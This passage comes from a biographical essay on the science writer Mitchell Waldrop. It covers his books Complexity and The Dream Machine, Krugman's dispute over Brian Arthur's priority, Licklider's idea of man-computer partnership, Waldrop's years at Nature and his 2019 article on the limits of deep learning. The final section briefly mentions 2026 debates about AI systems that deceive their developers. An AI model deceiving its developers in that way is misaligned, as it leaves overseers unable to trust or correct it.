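The first of these arguments is close to Waldrop's, and the Andersons could easily have come across his essay because they were writing for the same association. But people who think about intelligent machines for a while tend to reach this argument on their own, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the Andersons got it, or the name, from him. Waldrop has a good claim to the earliest known use of "machine ethics" in its present sense, but a much weaker claim to having started the field, because its founders could have done the same work under the same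 name without reading him.

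## Complexity, The Dream Machine and the years at Nature, 1991 to 2026

Waldrop left his staff job at *Science* in 1991 and freelanced for the next twelve years. He wrote articles for magazines such as *Scientific American*, *Discover* and *Fast Company*, as well as two long books, neither of them mainly about AI. *Complexity* follows researchers who wanted a general science of complicated systems, and *The Dream Machine* follows the psychologist who funded much of the early work on interactive computing.

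### The Santa Fe Institute

*Complexity: The Emerging Science at the Edge of Order and Chaos* (1992) is about the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico founded in 1984, largely by scientists from the nearby Los Alamos laboratory. Its members worked on complexity science, the study of systems, such as economies, ecosystems and brains, that have many interacting parts and whose collective behaviour is hard to predict from those parts.

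Christopher Langton, who appears at length in two chapters, devised a very small example in which an imaginary ant walks on a grid of white squares. The ant turns right on a white square and left on a black one, then switches the square's colour and steps forward. For about ten thousand steps it leaves a mess, but then it starts building a straight diagonal road and keeps going. The road isn't written into either rule, and the easiest way to discover it is to run the program. Langton also named the field of artificial life, in which researchers try to reproduce the behaviour of living things in computers and other artificial systems.

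Another of the book's main figures, John Holland of the University of Michigan, had developed genetic algorithms, programs that search for a solution by imitating evolution. The computer tries many candidate solutions, keeps the better ones, and mixes and alters them to make the next generation. Unlike the expert systems Waldrop had covered at *Science*, genetic algorithms do not require anyone to write down a specialist's rules first.

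Waldrop called the eighth chapter of *Complexity* (1992) "Waiting for Carnot", after the French engineer. In 1984 he had used Carnot to argue that practical AI work might one day lead to a general theory of intelligence. Complexity research, like AI, had plenty of working examples but no general theory.

### How a worse product can win

Waldrop opens *Complexity* with W. Brian Arthur, a Stanford economist who studied increasing returns, in which some goods get cheaper to make as a company makes more of them and some become more useful as more people use them. As the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur* explains, the second effect can let whichever product happens to get ahead take over the market. A larger network attracts more users until rivals can hardly enter the market, which economists call lock-in.

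A simplified version of the model in Arthur's best-known paper, from 1989, shows how much depends on luck. Suppose there are two video formats, A and B, and buyers arrive one at a time, in random order. Half are A-fans, who value A at 10 points and B at 4, and half are B-fans, who value B at 10 and A at 6. Every buyer also adds one point to a format for each person who already owns it, because more owners mean more films to rent.

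At first buyers follow their own taste, and the lead moves back and forth at random. But once A is five buyers ahead, a B-fan gets more from A (6 + 5 = 11, against 10), so everybody buys A from then on. If B gets seven ahead, the A-fans switch (4 + 7 = 11, against 10) and everybody buys B. One of these must happen eventually, on average after 35 buyers.

If everyone ends up with the same format, A is better, because it is worth 8 points to the average buyer and B is worth 7. Yet even when no buyer makes a foolish choice, B wins about 42 per cent of the time, because that is its chance, 5/(5 + 7), of getting seven ahead before A gets five ahead.

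Economists had a reason to be wary of increasing returns. In a standard competitive market, many firms have about the same costs, but if the largest firm always has the lowest cost, it can drive out the rest and the usual theory no longer applies. In *Foreword by Kenneth J. Arrow to Arthur's book*, the economist Kenneth Arrow (1994) recalled that increasing returns go back to the opening chapters of Adam Smith's *Wealth of Nations*, and that later English economists adopted competitive assumptions and quietly dropped Smith's point.

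### Krugman's objection

Waldrop portrays Arthur as an outsider whom the profession wouldn't listen to. When Arthur tells a former professor and the chairman of an economics department that he is working on increasing returns, the chairman replies that they don't exist, and the professor jokes that if they did, "we'd have to outlaw them".

Paul Krugman, who later won a Nobel prize partly for his own work on increasing returns, called this story pure fiction in *The Legend of Arthur* (1998). He was mostly attacking a *New Yorker* piece that repeated the story, but he named *Complexity* as the best-known earlier version. He pointed to a scene in the book in which Arthur explains his idea to a Norwegian trade theorist in a Vienna park in 1979 and baffles him. The theorist, Victor Norman, had a textbook in proof at the time with a whole chapter on increasing returns. Krugman suggested that Norman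 was baffled because Arthur thought the idea was new.

The publication dates support Krugman. Avinash Dixit and Joseph Stiglitz published an influential model of competition under increasing returns in 1977, and Krugman's first paper on the subject appeared in November 1979, according to his *An Increasing Returns Chronology*. A conference on increasing returns and trade met in Geneva in 1982, a year before Arthur finished his first paper. Mainstream journals had published about 140 papers on increasing returns by 1987, when, in Waldrop's account, the profession started to accept Arthur's ideas. Krugman was not neutral, since he was defending his own priority, but anyone can check the publication dates.

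Krugman had written to Waldrop when the book appeared. By Krugman's account, Waldrop replied that he knew of other people in the field but that including them would have distorted the story. Two weeks after *Slate* published Krugman's article, it printed letters about it, including one in which Waldrop gave a different explanation. He wrote that Arthur had been anxious for others to get credit, and that a passage naming them had been lost from the manuscript by mistake during late cuts. He took the blame for not noticing.

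Later printings of *Complexity* support Waldrop on this point. In them, Arthur says that several people were working on increasing returns by the early 1980s, including Krugman and Paul Romer, who applied the idea to economic growth. Arthur adds that he wanted a more general, mathematical account of how a market selects one of several possible outcomes over time.

But one paragraph doesn't do much to change the impression left by a whole chapter. In *The outsider to the narrow-minded profession*, Collins (2022) says the first chapter jarred when he reread the book after about twenty years, having studied economics in between. He accepts the point made in most of the letters, that Arthur was willing to credit other people. But he notes that Arthur, though presented as an outsider, held an endowed chair at Stanford at 37 and came to Santa Fe through Arrow, one of the most eminent economists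 then alive.

Arthur did make a contribution of his own. According to Page, Arthur's 1989 paper, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, has more than 13,000 citations and drew attention to how common such feedbacks are in the economy. The Santa Fe Institute published that assessment, so it comes from a friendly source, but it is hard to explain so many citations if the paper added nothing. Krugman thought Arthur's models were basically similar to ones Thomas Schelling had built in the 1970s.

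The episode exposes a weakness in one of Waldrop's methods. He tells the history of an idea through a person, which keeps general readers interested but makes him rely heavily on that person's memory of it.

### Licklider's partnership

His next book, *The Dream Machine* (2001), also centers on one person. It is a biography of the experimental psychologist J. C. R. Licklider and a history of computing from the 1930s onward.

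In the 1950s Licklider led the psychologists who worked on the radar operators' consoles for SAGE, the American air-defence system. Each of its 23 centres had up to 50 operators and a computer that could track as many as 400 aircraft. Waldrop wrote in the magazine article *Computing's Johnny Appleseed* (2000) that Licklider saw SAGE as an example of partnership between people and machines. People couldn't combine so much radar data without the computer, and the computer needed people to recognise what mattered in it.

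On most computers at the time, by contrast, a user handed in a stack of punched cards and came back later for the printout. This was fine for a payroll, where somebody had worked out every step in advance, but useless to a person who didn't yet know what question to ask.

Licklider wanted computers to help at that earlier stage. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) proposed a partnership in which people would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results, while computers did the routine work in between. Licklider had kept a record of his own working day and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting ready to think. For example, he spent hours plotting graphs that a computer might draw in seconds, and once he had them the answer was often obvious at a glance.

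Licklider didn't expect the partnership to last forever. In the same paper he cited an Air Force estimate that machines might do much of the thinking on military problems by themselves after about 1980. That would leave about five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen might be ten or five hundred.

### How he spent the Pentagon's money

In the autumn of 1962 Licklider went to ARPA, as DARPA was then called, to set up an office for computing research. IBM and the other big manufacturers were committed to punched cards, so he looked for scattered researchers at universities and think tanks who shared his aims and gave them grants. Waldrop's *DARPA and the Internet Revolution* lists some of them: Allen Newell and Herbert Simon at what is now Carnegie Mellon, John McCarthy at Stanford, and Douglas Engelbart, who later invented the mouse. Newell,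 Simon and McCarthy were founders of AI, so Licklider, who wanted computers to be people's partners, was also funding research on machines that could think for themselves.

His largest project was Project MAC at MIT. Computers cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, too much to give each user one. But a person at a keyboard spends most of the time reading or thinking, which leaves the machine idle. Time-sharing uses that idle time by switching one large computer rapidly among many terminals. If it gives twenty people a twentieth of a second each, everyone gets a turn every second and seems to have a private machine. By the mid-1960s the users of Project MAC had e-mail and bulletin boards.

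Licklider's enthusiasm for time-sharing had drawbacks. Engelbart had asked for a small local computer and an interactive workstation, but Licklider had him connect a display to a large machine in Santa Monica, hundreds of kilometres away, that was still being converted to time-sharing. *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO* (Kita, 2003) quotes Engelbart, who remembered the first year as very unproductive.

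In April 1963 Licklider sent his researchers a memo addressed to the "Intergalactic Computer Network". He feared that each group would build machines and languages that the others couldn't use, and he proposed linking their computers. He left ARPA in 1964, before any network was built. Two years later Robert Taylor, then head of the office, had three terminals in his room for three incompatible systems. He pitched a network to ARPA's director for about twenty minutes and got a million dollars to build it. This became the ARPANET, the direct forerunner of the internet, which got its first site in 1969.

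In DARPA's fiftieth-anniversary volume, Waldrop called this perhaps the most successful federal research programme in history. A harsher verdict was unlikely there, but the claim is defensible.

### Reviews and a second edition

Reviewers in 2001 liked *The Dream Machine*, with one substantial complaint. Kirkus Reviews gave it a star and praised Waldrop for correcting the popular account by crediting the personal computer to Licklider rather than to Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak. That goes too far, since Jobs and Wozniak did sell people computers. The Publishers Weekly reviewer estimated that only about a fifth of the book concerns Licklider, and the rest covers his teachers, colleagues and students. Licklider had died in 1990, before Waldrop could interview him, and the reviewer complained that the book relies mostly on secondary accounts.

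The wide cast of *The Dream Machine* is probably a strength. It shows how much other people contributed and spreads the credit further than the first chapter of *Complexity* did. In 2018, Eric Gade called the book the finest history of computing to date, in a reply on an internet history mailing list to a man whose thesis adviser had been Licklider.

The same year, Stripe Press, the publishing arm of the payments company Stripe, released a new edition. It includes Licklider's 1960 paper, the 1963 memo and a 1968 article he wrote with Taylor, according to the bookseller Sons and Daughters Books. *The Dream Machine* (2018), a notice on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, called the content essential and the volume one of the most beautiful in years.

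Licklider's computers are quite unlike the machines in Waldrop's 1987 essay, which was about robots and programs that make their own decisions and the values they would act on. In Licklider's scheme, a person keeps control of the goals and the final judgement, so the machine has less need for its own ethics. The scheme still requires some care, because a person who approves whatever the computer suggests has unintentionally handed over the judgement.

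Waldrop hasn't said that he changed his mind between the two books. *The Dream Machine* is a biography, and the vision in it is Licklider's. Licklider himself expected autonomous machines, and someone can admire his vision and still think that such machines will come and will need good values.

### The National Science Foundation and Nature

From 2003 to July 2006, Waldrop was a public affairs officer at the National Science Foundation. He helped plan an overhaul of its website, led teams of writers, illustrators and designers who produced science pages for it, and advised officials on dealing with the public. He also served as acting editor of the media affairs group. After freelancing again, he joined *Nature* in 2008.

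He had two jobs there. As editorial page editor, until 2010, he planned and edited the unsigned editorials at the front of the journal. These give *Nature*'s opinion on matters such as research budgets or scientific misconduct, so an editor has to get colleagues to agree on a position and then make sure the argument for it is sound. This takes a different skill from reporting, where the writer is supposed to keep the journal's opinion out.

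As features editor until 2016, he chose subjects for news features, commissioned writers and edited their drafts. According to *Nature*'s guidance for freelances, which the ScienceWriters meeting printed with his biography, features should have strong narratives and compelling characters and be written mainly for working scientists. *Complexity* would have fitted that description well, though the same emphasis on narrative and character perhaps contributed to the problems in its first chapter.

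### Writing on AI and computing, 2000 to 2019

Waldrop kept writing about AI, though never again as a regular beat. MIT Technology Review lists articles by him on quantum computing (2000), the mathematician Claude Shannon (2001) and grid computing (2002), in which many linked computers supply processing power on demand.

In 2003 he wrote there about software meant to help intelligence agencies find terrorist plots in masses of scattered data. In 1984 he had asked AI researchers to consider a program that listened in on telephone calls, and by 2003 governments were looking to buy tools of roughly that kind.

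His 2008 article, on Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, is closer to Licklider's ideas. Horvitz wanted programs to predict events that would surprise people. Seattle drivers already know that a certain bridge is jammed at rush hour, so his group modelled drivers' expectations as well as the traffic. The program could then warn them only about unusual jams.

Waldrop also wrote features for *Nature*. In "No drivers required" (February 2015), he suggested that completely driverless cars might be less than a decade away. This was about right for a few places. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2020. A year after the driverless-car feature, he wrote "The chips are down for Moore's law". Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Waldrop reported that the industry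 was about to stop planning around it because smaller transistors were running into problems of heat and cost. Companies would instead start with an application's needs and design chips to meet them. AI has since become the most lucrative of those applications.

In 2017 he wrote for *Technology Review* again, about a US government project to map the nerve cells and connections in a small piece of brain, partly in the hope of improving AI. In April 2025 the researchers published their map, which covers a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with about 200,000 cells and 500 million connections.

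His fullest later article on AI is "What are the limits of deep learning?", a news feature published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in January 2019. Deep learning trains many-layered networks of simple units on large numbers of examples. Waldrop opened with a photograph of a banana. One such network recognised the banana correctly, but classified it as a toaster after Google researchers added a small, brightly coloured sticker to the picture.

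He then described three other weaknesses. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the method, told him that a child doesn't need to hear the word "cow" ten thousand times to learn what a cow is. David Cox, who ran a joint laboratory of MIT and IBM, pointed out that a bank may have to explain why it refused a loan, and a network's output doesn't include reasons. Greg Wayne of Google's DeepMind doubted that existing systems could recognize that sofas and chairs are for sitting on.

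The remedies were mostly new kinds of network. One DeepMind system was given views of a scene from a few angles and had to predict how it would look from another, which pushed it to learn where the objects were. Another design, the graph network, took as input a set of objects and the relations between them. Researchers hoped that a program built to represent objects rather than pixels would learn faster and reason better.

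The article is a sound record of early 2019, but the field then advanced quickly, mostly because companies trained far larger networks on enormous amounts of text and images. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 could often learn a new task from a few examples in its instructions, and by 2026 the leading models can explain what a sofa is for from a photograph and write a program to arrange the room. Wayne's doubt is out of date. Hinton's is half out of date, since models now learn new tasks from few examples but still need vastly more training material than a child. The other two complaints have lasted better, because people can still design inputs that fool these systems and researchers can only partly explain how a model reaches an answer.

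### Recent work and present-day AI risks

Waldrop has since returned to physics. His fourth book, *Cosmic Origins* (2022), is a short history of how cosmologists came to understand the beginning of the universe and struggled to believe their own discoveries. He also wrote a research review on a similar subject, described in the John Templeton Foundation's *The Origins of the Universe*.

The Pulitzer Center lists Waldrop as a PNAS author in an entry dated 12 February 2025, but gives no article title. The entry shows he was still connected with the journal, but it isn't evidence of new writing about AI.

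Waldrop doesn't seem to have taken a public position on the AI risks debated in 2026, such as systems that deceive their developers or help someone build a weapon. The closest he comes is on his website, where he asks how people should adjust to information technologies that make society freer and more collaborative, "and yet more divided and dangerous". He doesn't mention AI there.
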